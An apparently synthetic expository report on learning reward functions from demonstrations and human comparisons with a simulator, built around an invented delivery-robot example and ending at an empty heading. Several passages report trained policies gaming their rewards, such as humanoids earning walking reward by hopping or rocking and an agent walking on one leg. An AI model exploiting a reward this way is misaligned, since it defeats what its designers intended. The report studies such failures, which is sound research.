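# Learning reward functions from human preferences and demonstrations with a simulator, and what this does not tell us about logged data

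## The task, the data and the three uses of a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number attached to each situation or action, and textbooks mostly treat it as given. Reward learning instead infers it from people, either from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task (inverse reinforcement learning), or from comparisons, in which someone judges one piece of behaviour better than another (preference-based reinforcement learning).

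Preferences and demonstrations are both ways of finding out what people want. Anyone who plans to deploy the resulting behaviour also needs a different kind of evidence, which shows how well it will perform. A simulator provides this evidence so easily that it can be overlooked, but a fixed record of past behaviour may not provide it at all.

### Decision processes without a reward

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that scores states or actions. Reward learning starts from an MDP without the reward function, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) write as MDP\R in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

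A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state to the end of an episode produces one trajectory, or rollout. The policy's value is the expected sum of rewards over an episode. (Many papers also multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below one, so that later rewards count for less. The episodes in the running example below are short and γ is 1.)

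Much of the theory assumes a linear reward. Let φ(s) be a list of features of state s, such as whether a collision has just happened, and let w be a list of weights, one per feature. Then R(s) = w·φ(s), and the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[Σ w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The weights do not depend on what happens during the episode, so they can be moved outside the expectation. This leaves μ(π), the vector of feature expectations, which lists the expected total of each feature over an episode under π. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, some of the features recorded the car's lane. For a driver who avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, the lane entries, rescaled to fractions of driving time, were about 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle and 0.13 for the left.

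So the value has two factors. The weights w capture everything about what people want, and μ captures everything about what the policy brings about in its environment. Demonstrations and comparisons are evidence about w, but they are evidence about a new policy's μ only to the extent that the policy resembles recorded behaviour. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations therefore have nearly equal value under any weights of bounded size. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) concludes that a learner who matches the expert's μ will perform about as well as the expert even with the wrong reward. Checking the match, though, requires knowing the learner's μ.

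A linear reward is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be complicated. Abbeel and Ng point out that the form is fully general if every state–action pair has its own feature. Many current methods instead use a neural network for the reward. A policy's value is still its expected sum of rewards, but no short vector μ is enough to compute that value for every reward the network can represent.

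### A delivery robot

This report uses a small invented example throughout. In each episode, a delivery robot chooses ten times whether to drive the next stretch of its round fast or carefully. The features are the numbers of deliveries and near-collisions, and the reward is deliveries minus c times near-collisions, where nobody has specified the value of c.

| Policy | Chance of choosing fast | Expected deliveries | Expected near-collisions | Value | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
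|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 10 − c | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Policy A | 0.9 | 14 | 4 | 14 − 4c | 10 | 6 | −6 |
| Policy B | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 − 0.5c | 7.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

Of the three, policy A is best when c is below 4/3, the demonstrator is best when c is between 4/3 and 4, and policy B is best when c is above 4.

Policy A drives fast three times as often as the demonstrator but has four times as many near-collisions, because a fast stretch is more dangerous when it follows another fast one. The reward is still linear in the number of near-collisions, though not in the number of fast choices. It therefore penalizes the fourth near-collision in an episode no more than the first, and an operator who wants later ones penalized more needs to add another feature.

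Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so doubling every weight doesn't change how policies rank. As long as deliveries are worth having, we can therefore fix their weight at 1 without losing generality. With two features, this leaves one unknown weight.

### Why people infer rewards instead of writing them down

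If a reward had only one unknown weight, an operator might be able to state its value, but real tasks have more. For highway driving, Abbeel and Ng list following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, choice of lane and the frequency of lane changes. They say they can drive but could not confidently state the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

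This practice has a poor published record. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded hints about how to drive as well as outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The review also recommends working out which trade-offs a reward implies. For the robot, setting c = 3 means that three more deliveries make up for one more near-collision, and the operator may not agree with that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a general reason why such errors survive. Designers check that the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, and the agent then meets a scenario they did not think of.

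Language models now write reward functions too, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But the same paper gives reason to doubt that the difficulty is going away. On a benchmark of simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the paper also describes hand-scripted policies that earned comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which anyone can see is not walking. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching an itch also pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. *RDA* (2026), which describes another automatic reward designer, reports that a humanoid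 meant to push a package smoothly kicked or threw it instead, under both a human-written reward and a machine-written one.

In medicine, the difficulty is more with the priorities themselves. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) observe that efficacy, side effects and discomfort appear on different timescales and that their relative importance is uncertain. Earlier clinical work had relied on mortality alone, a single physiological variable or severity score, or fairly ad hoc weightings.

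Inference helps because people can often show or recognise good behaviour that they cannot score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argues for comparisons in particular, since a person can tell a good backflip from a bad one without being able to operate a one-legged simulated robot. But inference does not remove the need for a designer. In Shi and Knox's method, people derive measurable outcomes from the task's objectives and choose among them. Comparisons serve only to fit the weights. If nobody records near-collisions, collecting more comparisons will not produce a value for c.

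### What a simulator is for

A simulator here means a system in which we can run any policy whenever we want and easily get new trajectories without causing harm. Reward-learning methods use simulators for three purposes, which papers rarely distinguish.

One use of the simulator is to run the current policy so that the reward can be corrected. Suppose the first guess for the robot is c = 0.5. Training on that reward leads to something like policy A, and rollouts show four near-collisions per episode where the demonstrator had one, so c has to rise. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats this kind of correction. It chooses weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, trains a policy on them, estimates that policy's μ, and starts again. Christiano and colleagues tested training without the correction by collecting all their comparisons at the start, before the policy had reached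 the states it would later visit. The learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but did not try to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

A simulator can also produce behaviour for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, cut from rollouts of the policy in training, and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to train the backflip. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) stresses that generating such clips normally requires either a high-fidelity simulator or physical trials that may be unsafe. Shi and Knox avoid rollouts by making up the outcomes and asking which the person would prefer, for example 12 deliveries with two near-collisions or 9 with none. This is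 only a partial solution, because people then judge figures rather than behaviour, and there may be no policy that achieves those figures.

The last use of the simulator is to measure the finished policy. Running the policy many times and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of its value, as Knox and colleagues note. If near-collisions per episode have a standard deviation of 2, then 10,000 rollouts of policy A estimate their mean with a standard error of 0.02. The rollouts don't have to be repeated when opinions about c change, since the same μ can be rescored under any weights. But they don't determine c, and even with μ known exactly, policy A's value could be anywhere from 10 at c = 1 to −6 at c = 5.

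The simulator's three uses should have separate names because some have better substitutes than others. People can compare old recordings instead of fresh rollouts, and this sometimes works well. Measuring a policy that nobody has ever run is much harder.

### When there is only a log

Prasad and colleagues contrast these interactive settings with the batch setting, where one has only a fixed collection of past trajectories. Their case is weaning intensive-care patients from mechanical ventilation. There, as in education and finance, trying a new policy is risky, while logging current practice is fairly easy. The people who produced the data were competent but not optimal, and the transition probabilities are unknown. Prasad and colleagues go on to propose restricting the reward itself to an admissible set.

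None of the three uses is available with only logged patient data. Nobody can run the current policy to see where its reward goes wrong, generate behaviour that the log lacks, or test the finished policy before it reaches a patient. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) draws the same distinction between methods. Learning from demonstrations commonly assumes access to the environment's dynamics, and so to potentially unlimited rollouts, while the offline version allows no further interaction and cannot explore behaviour missing from the data.

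In the batch setting, the robot's data consist only of the demonstrator's episodes. Averaging over them gives the demonstrator's own feature expectations, (10, 1). The pair (14, 4) belongs to a much less careful policy, and no episodes from that policy are available to average, so it has to be estimated from the demonstrator's episodes.

### Exact simulators, live environments and learned models

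A simulator can be exact or approximate, so whether a project has one is not always a yes-or-no question. An exact simulator reproduces the transition probabilities of the environment in which the policy will work. A video game is its own exact simulator, and in a sense text generation is too. Sun and van der Schaar point out that when a language model adds a word, the next state is the old text with the word appended, so the dynamics are known and only the reward is missing. This stops being true once the episode includes a user's replies. A physics engine is exact for a benchmark defined inside it and approximate for a physical machine. Shin and colleagues count transfer from simulation to the physical machine as a difficult problem in its own right.

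The live environment gives correct trajectories by definition. It can serve all three purposes, but each rollout takes time, costs money and may hurt someone, so it does not count as a simulator here.

A model learned from data is the case most likely to mislead. Once its transition probabilities are fitted to the log, it can generate unlimited rollouts, as a simulator can. It may be nearly as good as a simulator for policies close to the logged behaviour, but farther away its output depends on the modeller's assumptions. Suppose someone assumes that the robot's near-collisions rise linearly with the number of fast choices, and fits the line through the all-careful episodes (0.5 near-collisions at zero fast choices) and the demonstrator's average (1 at three). At policy A's nine fast choices, the line gives 2 near-collisions, but the true number is 4. With c = 2, policy A then appears to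 be worth 10, more than the demonstrator's 8, when it is really worth 6. Generating more rollouts from the fitted model would reduce sampling error but would not correct this mistake.

### The order of the work

1. Write down the states, the actions, the length of an episode and the features people care about, and confirm that the data record those features.
2. Establish what is available: an exact simulator, an approximate one, limited live trials, or only a log. For a log, find out which policy produced it and with what action probabilities.
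3. Collect demonstrations, comparisons or both, and fit the reward, keeping track of which other weights would fit about as well.
4. Test the learned reward on behaviour that played no part in fitting it.
5. Train a policy and obtain its feature expectations, by rollouts where there is a simulator and otherwise by an estimate from the log that carries its own margin of error.
6. Bound the policy's value over the weights that remain plausible and over the error in the feature expectations, and compare the bound with the value of current practice.

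## Learning a reward from demonstrations with a simulator

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* points out that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between two coupled steps. One step adjusts the reward, and the other uses the simulator to find out how a policy trained on that reward behaves.

### The feature-matching loop

With a linear reward, the loop runs as follows.

1. Average the total of each feature over the demonstrated episodes. This estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, and needs only the recordings.
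2. Choose some starting weights w.
3. Train a policy to earn as much as it can of the reward w·φ. This needs the simulator, and it is the expensive step.
4. Run the trained policy many times and average its features to get μ(π). This also needs the simulator.
5. Move the weights along the difference, w ← w + η(μ_E − μ(π)), where η is a small step size. A feature that the demonstrator collected more of than the policy did gains weight. This is only arithmetic.
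6. Return to step 3, and stop when the difference is close to zero.

In the delivery robot example, assume that the demonstrator's averages (10 deliveries, 1 near-collision) are exact and that training always finds the best of the three policies in the earlier table. The loop starts at c = 0.5, with weights of 1 on deliveries and −0.5 on near-collisions. Training returns policy A, whose features are (14, 4). Subtracting these from the demonstrator's averages gives a difference of (−4, −3). With η = 0.15, the new weights are 0.4 and −0.95. Dividing by the weight on deliveries gives c ≈ 2.4. The best policy is now the demonstrator's own, so the difference is zero and the loop stops.

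If the loop starts at c = 6 instead, training returns policy B twice before the loop reaches weights of 1.6 and −5.85 (c ≈ 3.7) and stops. The two runs used the same perfect data and both reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but they end with different penalties for a near-collision.

This could matter later if, for example, a new route makes it possible to complete 9 deliveries with 0.6 near-collisions. The demonstrator's old policy still scores 0.05 higher under the first reward (both scores round to 7.6), while the new route scores higher under the second by nearly half a delivery.

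### Apprenticeship learning and the interval for c

The loop above moves the weights by a fixed rule. Abbeel and Ng instead solve a small optimization problem in each pass. Given the policies found so far, with feature expectations μ(0), μ(1) and so on, they choose the weights that solve

maximize t over w and t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(j) + t for every j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

Here t is the demonstrator's margin over the best of the earlier policies. The algorithm stops when the largest achievable t falls below a chosen ε. At least one of the policies found by then does almost as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. With k features, the number of passes grows roughly as k/((1−γ)²ε²), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

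The same inequality, with t set to zero, shows what demonstrations can establish about the robot. If the demonstrator is optimal, then

- against policy A, 10 − c ≥ 14 − 4c, so c ≥ 4/3;
- against policy B, 10 − c ≥ 8 − 0.5c, so c ≤ 4.

Any c between 4/3 and 4 explains the demonstrations perfectly, so the two runs above could stop at different places. More recordings of the same behaviour would not narrow this range, because μ_E is already exact, but more alternatives would. If the new route had been open when the demonstrator was driving, turning it down would have implied 10 − c ≥ 9 − 0.6c, which lowers the upper limit from 4 to 2.5. The simulator helps here by finding policies that the demonstrator could have followed but did not.

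Abbeel and Ng's experiments suggest that this approach needs few demonstrations. On a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, where each region had its own unknown reward and 30% of moves failed, it approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than methods that copied the expert's actions. Their theoretical guarantee requires many more. To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ, it requires 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories, or about 100,000 for k = 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence. In their driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, as judged by eye. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful driver and +0.23 for one who was trying to hit other cars.

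The method's weakness is how it picks a final policy. It produces a list of policies, and someone either chooses one by inspection, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving, or mixes them at random. A mixture can match an operator's averages even though no single episode looks like the operator's driving. For example, if a less efficient robot operator averaged 8.9 deliveries and one near-collision per episode, following policy A in one episode out of seven and policy B in the other six would give the same averages.

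### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection. Many mixtures match the same features, and nothing in the earlier method says which to prefer. They choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. Where actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

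P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f_ζ) over all paths,

where f_ζ is the vector of feature totals along path ζ. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

Fitting the weights now means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. If f̃ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals, the average log-likelihood is

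L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of the first term is f̃. For the second, differentiating Z brings down a factor f_ζ from each exponential, so

∇ log Z(w) = Σ f_ζ exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w) = Σ P(ζ | w) f_ζ.

The gradient is therefore f̃ minus the expected feature totals under the model, which is the update in step 5 of the loop. L is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global.

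Doubling every weight doesn't change how policies rank, but it makes this model put more probability on the best paths. The length of the fitted weight vector therefore reflects how consistently the demonstrator chose those paths. For the robot, one would fit both weights and calculate c as their ratio.

Large problems have too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two passes. The backward pass starts from the end of the episode and adds up the exponentiated rewards of every path that can follow each action, which gives the action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the initial state distribution and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Both passes use the transition probabilities, so being able to run a policy in a simulator is not enough. When outcomes are random, the method also relies on an approximation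 that holds if the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The test was unusually large for its time, using GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These gains are modest, and the strongest argument for the method is probably that it gives a proper probability for every route, including those of drivers who are not quite optimal.

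Recent work still uses this form of gradient. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) allows nonlinear rewards, so it replaces the features with the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters. The update is still the difference between an expectation under the learned policy and an average over demonstrations. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a neural-network reward and updates it after each new observation of the expert, without waiting for complete trajectories. It still samples trajectories from an inner policy to compare with the expert's behavior.

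### Adversarial methods

A few hand-picked features can leave out something the reward depends on. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the reward be any function of state and action. They use the occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Occupancies are feature expectations with one feature for every state–action pair. Ho and Ermon prove that if the policy gets an entropy bonus and complicated rewards are not penalized, learning a reward and then training a policy on it yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

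Exact matching would be a mistake with a finite number of demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state that the expert happened not to visit in the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore minimize a smoother distance between the two occupancy measures. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a classifier D to tell the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the classifier's objective as

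maximize over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The policy trains in the simulator to make this classification fail. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that, with an ideal classifier, the procedure minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy term. Unlike the two passes of Ziebart and colleagues, it doesn't need a table of transition probabilities; it only needs to run the current policy. Ho and Ermon report that it outperformed competing methods by a wide margin on high-dimensional physics tasks.

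Once GAIL's learner imitates the expert perfectly, though, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) concludes that this makes the classifier unsuitable as a reward. It can't rank two new policies, and we can't use it to retrain the robot after its surroundings change.

Their alternative, AIRL, builds the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier:

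D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)).

The policy's training signal is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. At the optimum D is again 0.5, but now this means that f equals log π, so f still contains information about which actions are better. By itself f is not yet a portable reward, because it scores each action by its long-run consequences in the training environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it as

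f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h terms can absorb the long-run consequences and leave g as the reward for being in a state. g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a further condition on the dynamics holds. The constant would be harmless for the robot, since every episode has ten stretches and every policy would gain the same amount. When a policy can end an episode early or prolong it, adding a constant can change which policy is best.

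Fu and colleagues report that AIRL performs about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation and much better when the environment changes between learning the reward and using it. AIRL is therefore the better choice when the goal is to learn the reward itself. But its guarantee depends on conditions that many real tasks violate, and the robot's random near-collisions violate the first.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

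The methods so far return a single reward, or none. For the robot, a single number such as c = 2.4 would hide the fact that 3.7 fits equally well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a probability distribution over rewards instead. They start from a prior and update it with a model of how the demonstrator acts, usually called the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b, R)).

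Here Q*(s, a, R) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter α represents confidence in the demonstrator. When α = 0 the actions are random, and when α is large the demonstrator almost always picks the best one. The posterior over rewards is proportional to the prior times the product of these probabilities over all demonstrated actions.

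To simplify the robot example, suppose the operator chooses once a day whether to run policy A, policy B or the demonstrator's policy. Q* for each choice is then the value of that policy. Let α = 1, and let the prior give equal weight to four values of c.

| c | Chance of choosing the demonstrator's policy | Posterior after one such choice | Posterior after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 13% | below 0.1% |
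| 2 | 0.67 | 35% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 32% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 20% | 0.2% |

A demonstrator with c = 1 or c = 5 may sometimes choose this policy by mistake, so one observation doesn't rule those values out, though ten nearly do. The main advantage of the Bayesian version is that it allows for such mistakes, whereas the hard limits at 4/3 and 4 hold only if the demonstrator never errs.

In the table, the posterior comes to favour c = 2 over c = 3 by two to one, even though both values lie inside the interval, where perfect demonstrations cannot distinguish them. At c = 3, policy B is only half a delivery worse than the demonstrator's policy, so a noisy operator should have picked it more often. This inference depends entirely on the assumed noise. With α = 10, the chance of choosing the demonstrator's policy exceeds 0.99 under both values, so ten choices barely separate them. If the operator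 chose the policy out of habit rather than by weighing the alternatives each day, the extra confidence in c = 2 is spurious.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best single policy on average is the one that is optimal for the mean of the posterior. For the robot, this follows because the value is linear in c. The spread of the posterior can be used to bound how badly a policy might do.

Computing the posterior is slow because each candidate reward has its own Q*, which requires solving the control problem again. The sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves to a neighbouring reward at each step and replans only when the old policy stops being optimal. Replanning usually takes a few iterations. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, PolicyWalk's rewards and policies were substantially closer to the true ones than those of an earlier non-Bayesian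 algorithm. The denominator in the formula above changes with R, so it doesn't cancel when comparing two rewards, and a reimplementation should keep it. The paper's proof that the sampler converges quickly leaves it out.

Ziebart and colleagues criticize the Boltzmann model for comparing actions one at a time. If three routes are equally good, but one branches off at the first junction and the other two separate later, the model gives the first route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. A distribution over whole paths gives each route a third. In the taxi data, the action-level model predicted routes nearly as well as the path-level model (77.7% of distance against 78.8%), so the flaw may be small in practice.

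*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by sampling the action values first and deriving the reward from them, which is much easier than finding the optimal values for a given reward. The method scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and also handles continuous states.

### The cost of training a policy inside every update

Almost all of these methods require solving, or partly solving, a control problem each time the reward changes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that with |A| actions and episodes of T steps, the standard loop needs on the order of |A|^T interactions on some tasks to get within half the optimal value of the expert. For the robot, with two actions and 10 steps, that is 2^10, or about a thousand. With 1,000 steps, the number has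 over 300 digits.

The bad cases look like a branching tree with a reward at only one of its many endpoints. The learner has to search the whole tree to find the reward, and search again when the reward moves. The demonstrations show where the expert goes, so Swamy and colleagues start practice episodes from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms learns the last decision first, from states that the expert reached just before the end, then the second-to-last decision, and so on backwards. The number of interactions then grows only polynomially with the episode length.

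However, a learner that always practises from the expert's states may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, and in the worst case its shortfall grows with the square of the episode length instead of linearly. The paper's practical method, FILTER, therefore starts some episodes from expert states and the rest from the usual starting states. With 25 demonstrations per task and random actions injected to make imitation harder, it found good policies faster than a strong version of GAIL in four of five simulated environments. An even split worked best for walking robots, and starting only from expert states worked best for a maze.

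Unlike running policies, these resets require placing the system in an arbitrary state, which is easy in most software but usually impossible with a physical robot halfway through a task. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by giving the inner step a weaker goal. At c = 1, for instance, the best of the robot's three policies is A, worth 10, but the inner step doesn't need to find A because the aim is to imitate the demonstrator, who earns 9 under that reward.

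They prove that this is enough. Let Reg_π be the learner's total shortfall against the expert over N rewards, and let Reg_f measure how far the choice of rewards fell short of the best choice in hindsight. Then the average policy's shortfall under the true reward is at most

Reg_π/N + H·Reg_f/N,

where H is the episode length. The argument is short. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the average gap under it cannot exceed the average gap under the most unfavourable candidate. The rewards actually chosen come close to that worst case, and under those rewards the learner keeps up with the expert.

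Ren and colleagues give two algorithms that meet the condition. HyPE trains on a mixture of the expert's transitions and the learner's own, so the learner has data from good states without having to find them. HyPER also fits a model of the environment to that mixture and resets inside the model. In each round, HyPER runs the newest policy in the real environment and refits the model to the resulting data, which corrects the model in the states the policy now visits. A model fitted once to a fixed log is not corrected in this way.

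On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER both reached expert performance with fewer interactions than the alternatives. HyPER used 150,000 steps, while the others had a million. In a large maze, the earlier interactive methods earned no reward, including FILTER, which had done well on the same maze in its original paper. Ren and colleagues explain that those earlier results had also relied on mixing in expert data, which the FILTER paper did not mention. HyPE did worse than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions and needs no simulator, but HyPER did better than cloning without resets in the real environment.

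Both papers add random actions to the walking tasks because behavioural cloning already matches the expert when demonstrations are plentiful. If the goal is only to repeat the demonstrator's behaviour under the same conditions, it makes sense to try cloning before learning a reward.

Other work speeds up the inner step in similar ways. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds expert transitions to the learner's memory and uses the expert's next action when estimating how good a state is. It reports that the learner reaches expert performance significantly faster on standard simulated tasks. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses methods from offline reinforcement learning to keep the learner near states the expert visits.

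A more radical remedy is to remove the loop. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reviews several attempts and finds a weakness in each. One assigns a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrations and 0 for everything else, which provides little information about what the expert wanted. Another learns action values directly, but the reward they imply is not very accurate. A third works only when the reward depends on the state alone. Swamy and colleagues add that action values mix the reward with the environment's dynamics, so demonstrations from cars with different handling could give inconsistent results.

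*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) takes this route further. It fits a diffusion policy, a kind of generative model, to the demonstrations. Such a model estimates how the log-probability of an action changes as the action shifts slightly. Under the maximum-entropy assumption this slope equals the slope of the action value,

∇_a log π*(a | s) = ∇_a Q*(s, a),

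so the demonstrations directly indicate which nearby actions the expert would have liked more or less. The method recovers a reward from these slopes and trains a policy on it, each once. Its signal is local, however. The robot's demonstrations could show how the operator feels about driving slightly faster, but a reward for policy A's much faster driving would still be an extrapolation.

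## Learning a reward from comparisons of simulated behaviour

Perfect demonstrations were consistent with any penalty between 4/3 and 4 for the robot's near-collisions. Comparisons can narrow this range because the two recordings a person compares may show choices the demonstrator never faced.

### The comparison loop

Most later work builds on the loop of Christiano and colleagues. The loop uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward function, and repeats four steps.

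1. Run the current policy in the simulator and train it, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn more of the learned reward.
2. Cut pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories.
3. Show each pair to a person, who picks a clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The system discards answers of "can't tell".
4. Refit the reward to the answers collected so far.

Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model. If R(X) is the sum of the learned rewards over clip X, then

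P(X preferred to Y) = exp R(X) / (exp R(X) + exp R(Y)),

which is the logistic function of R(X) − R(Y). Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game from the difference in ratings in the same way. The best-fitting reward minimizes the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ log P(X preferred to Y) + (1 − μ) log P(Y preferred to X)],

where the sum runs over all compared pairs and μ is 1 for the answer "X", 0 for "Y" and 0.5 for a tie.

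Suppose clip X shows the delivery robot making 3 deliveries with 1 near-collision, and clip Y shows 1 delivery with none. Their rewards are 3 − c and 1, so the difference is 2 − c. The chance of preferring X is then 0.62 if c = 1.5 and 0.18 if c = 3.5. If the person answers "Y", the loss is 0.97 for c = 1.5 and 0.20 for c = 3.5. That answer had a probability of 0.38 under c = 1.5 and 0.82 under c = 3.5, so it favours c = 3.5 by about 2.2 to 1.

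That is weak evidence, but it accumulates. If c is 3.5, ten such questions will typically get eight answers of "Y" and two of "X", which together favour 3.5 over 1.5 by about 40 to 1. This assumes the ten judgements are independent. They would not be if the same person judged the same pair ten times, because that person would mostly be recalling earlier answers.

With a linear reward, each answer moves the weights in the direction

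(μ − P(X preferred to Y)) · (f_X − f_Y),

where f_X and f_Y are the feature totals of the two clips. In the loops for demonstrations, every update required solving a control problem. Here it needs only two recorded clips. Fitting the reward is therefore ordinary classification, and the simulator is needed only to produce clips worth comparing and to train the policy.

### The 2017 results and PEBBLE

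Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true rewards from the learner. On the robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. Agents improved substantially on most games, but the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent scored higher than one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm. The researchers also used the loop to train a simulated half-cheetah to run on one leg (800 answers) and an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic (about 1,300).

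People took three to five seconds per answer. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The human results come from single runs, and the researchers answered the questions for two of the robotics tasks and all of the new behaviours. Contractors answered the rest using written criteria. For a one-legged hopper, for example, they were to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker. So the experiments show that comparisons can convey a criterion people already have, but provide weaker evidence about cases where people are still working out what they want.

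The 2017 loop wasted simulated experience. Because the reward kept changing, Christiano and colleagues chose training algorithms that learn from fresh trajectories and then discard them. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead stores all past experience and rescores it whenever the reward changes. For example, a stored stretch with 2 deliveries and 1 near-collision scores 0.5 when the estimate of c is 1.5, and −1.5 when the estimate rises to 3.5. Rescoring needs no new rollouts, and it keeps the policy from training on a mixture of old and new rewards.

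PEBBLE also changes how training begins. An untrained policy acts at random, and comparing two clips of aimless movement reveals little. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by starting from demonstrations. PEBBLE first trains the policy to visit as many different states as it can, using a temporary reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. The first clips people compare then show more varied behaviour.

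On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward after 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. When Lee and colleagues added the two changes one at a time on a four-legged walker, rescoring improved performance by a large amount and exploration improved it further.

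They also answered questions themselves, and taught a backflip with 50 answers, where the 2017 experiment had used 900. This was not a controlled comparison, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the algorithm. In another test, an agent trained on a benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 answers, they trained an agent that walked on both legs.

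### Clip length, reward scale and timing

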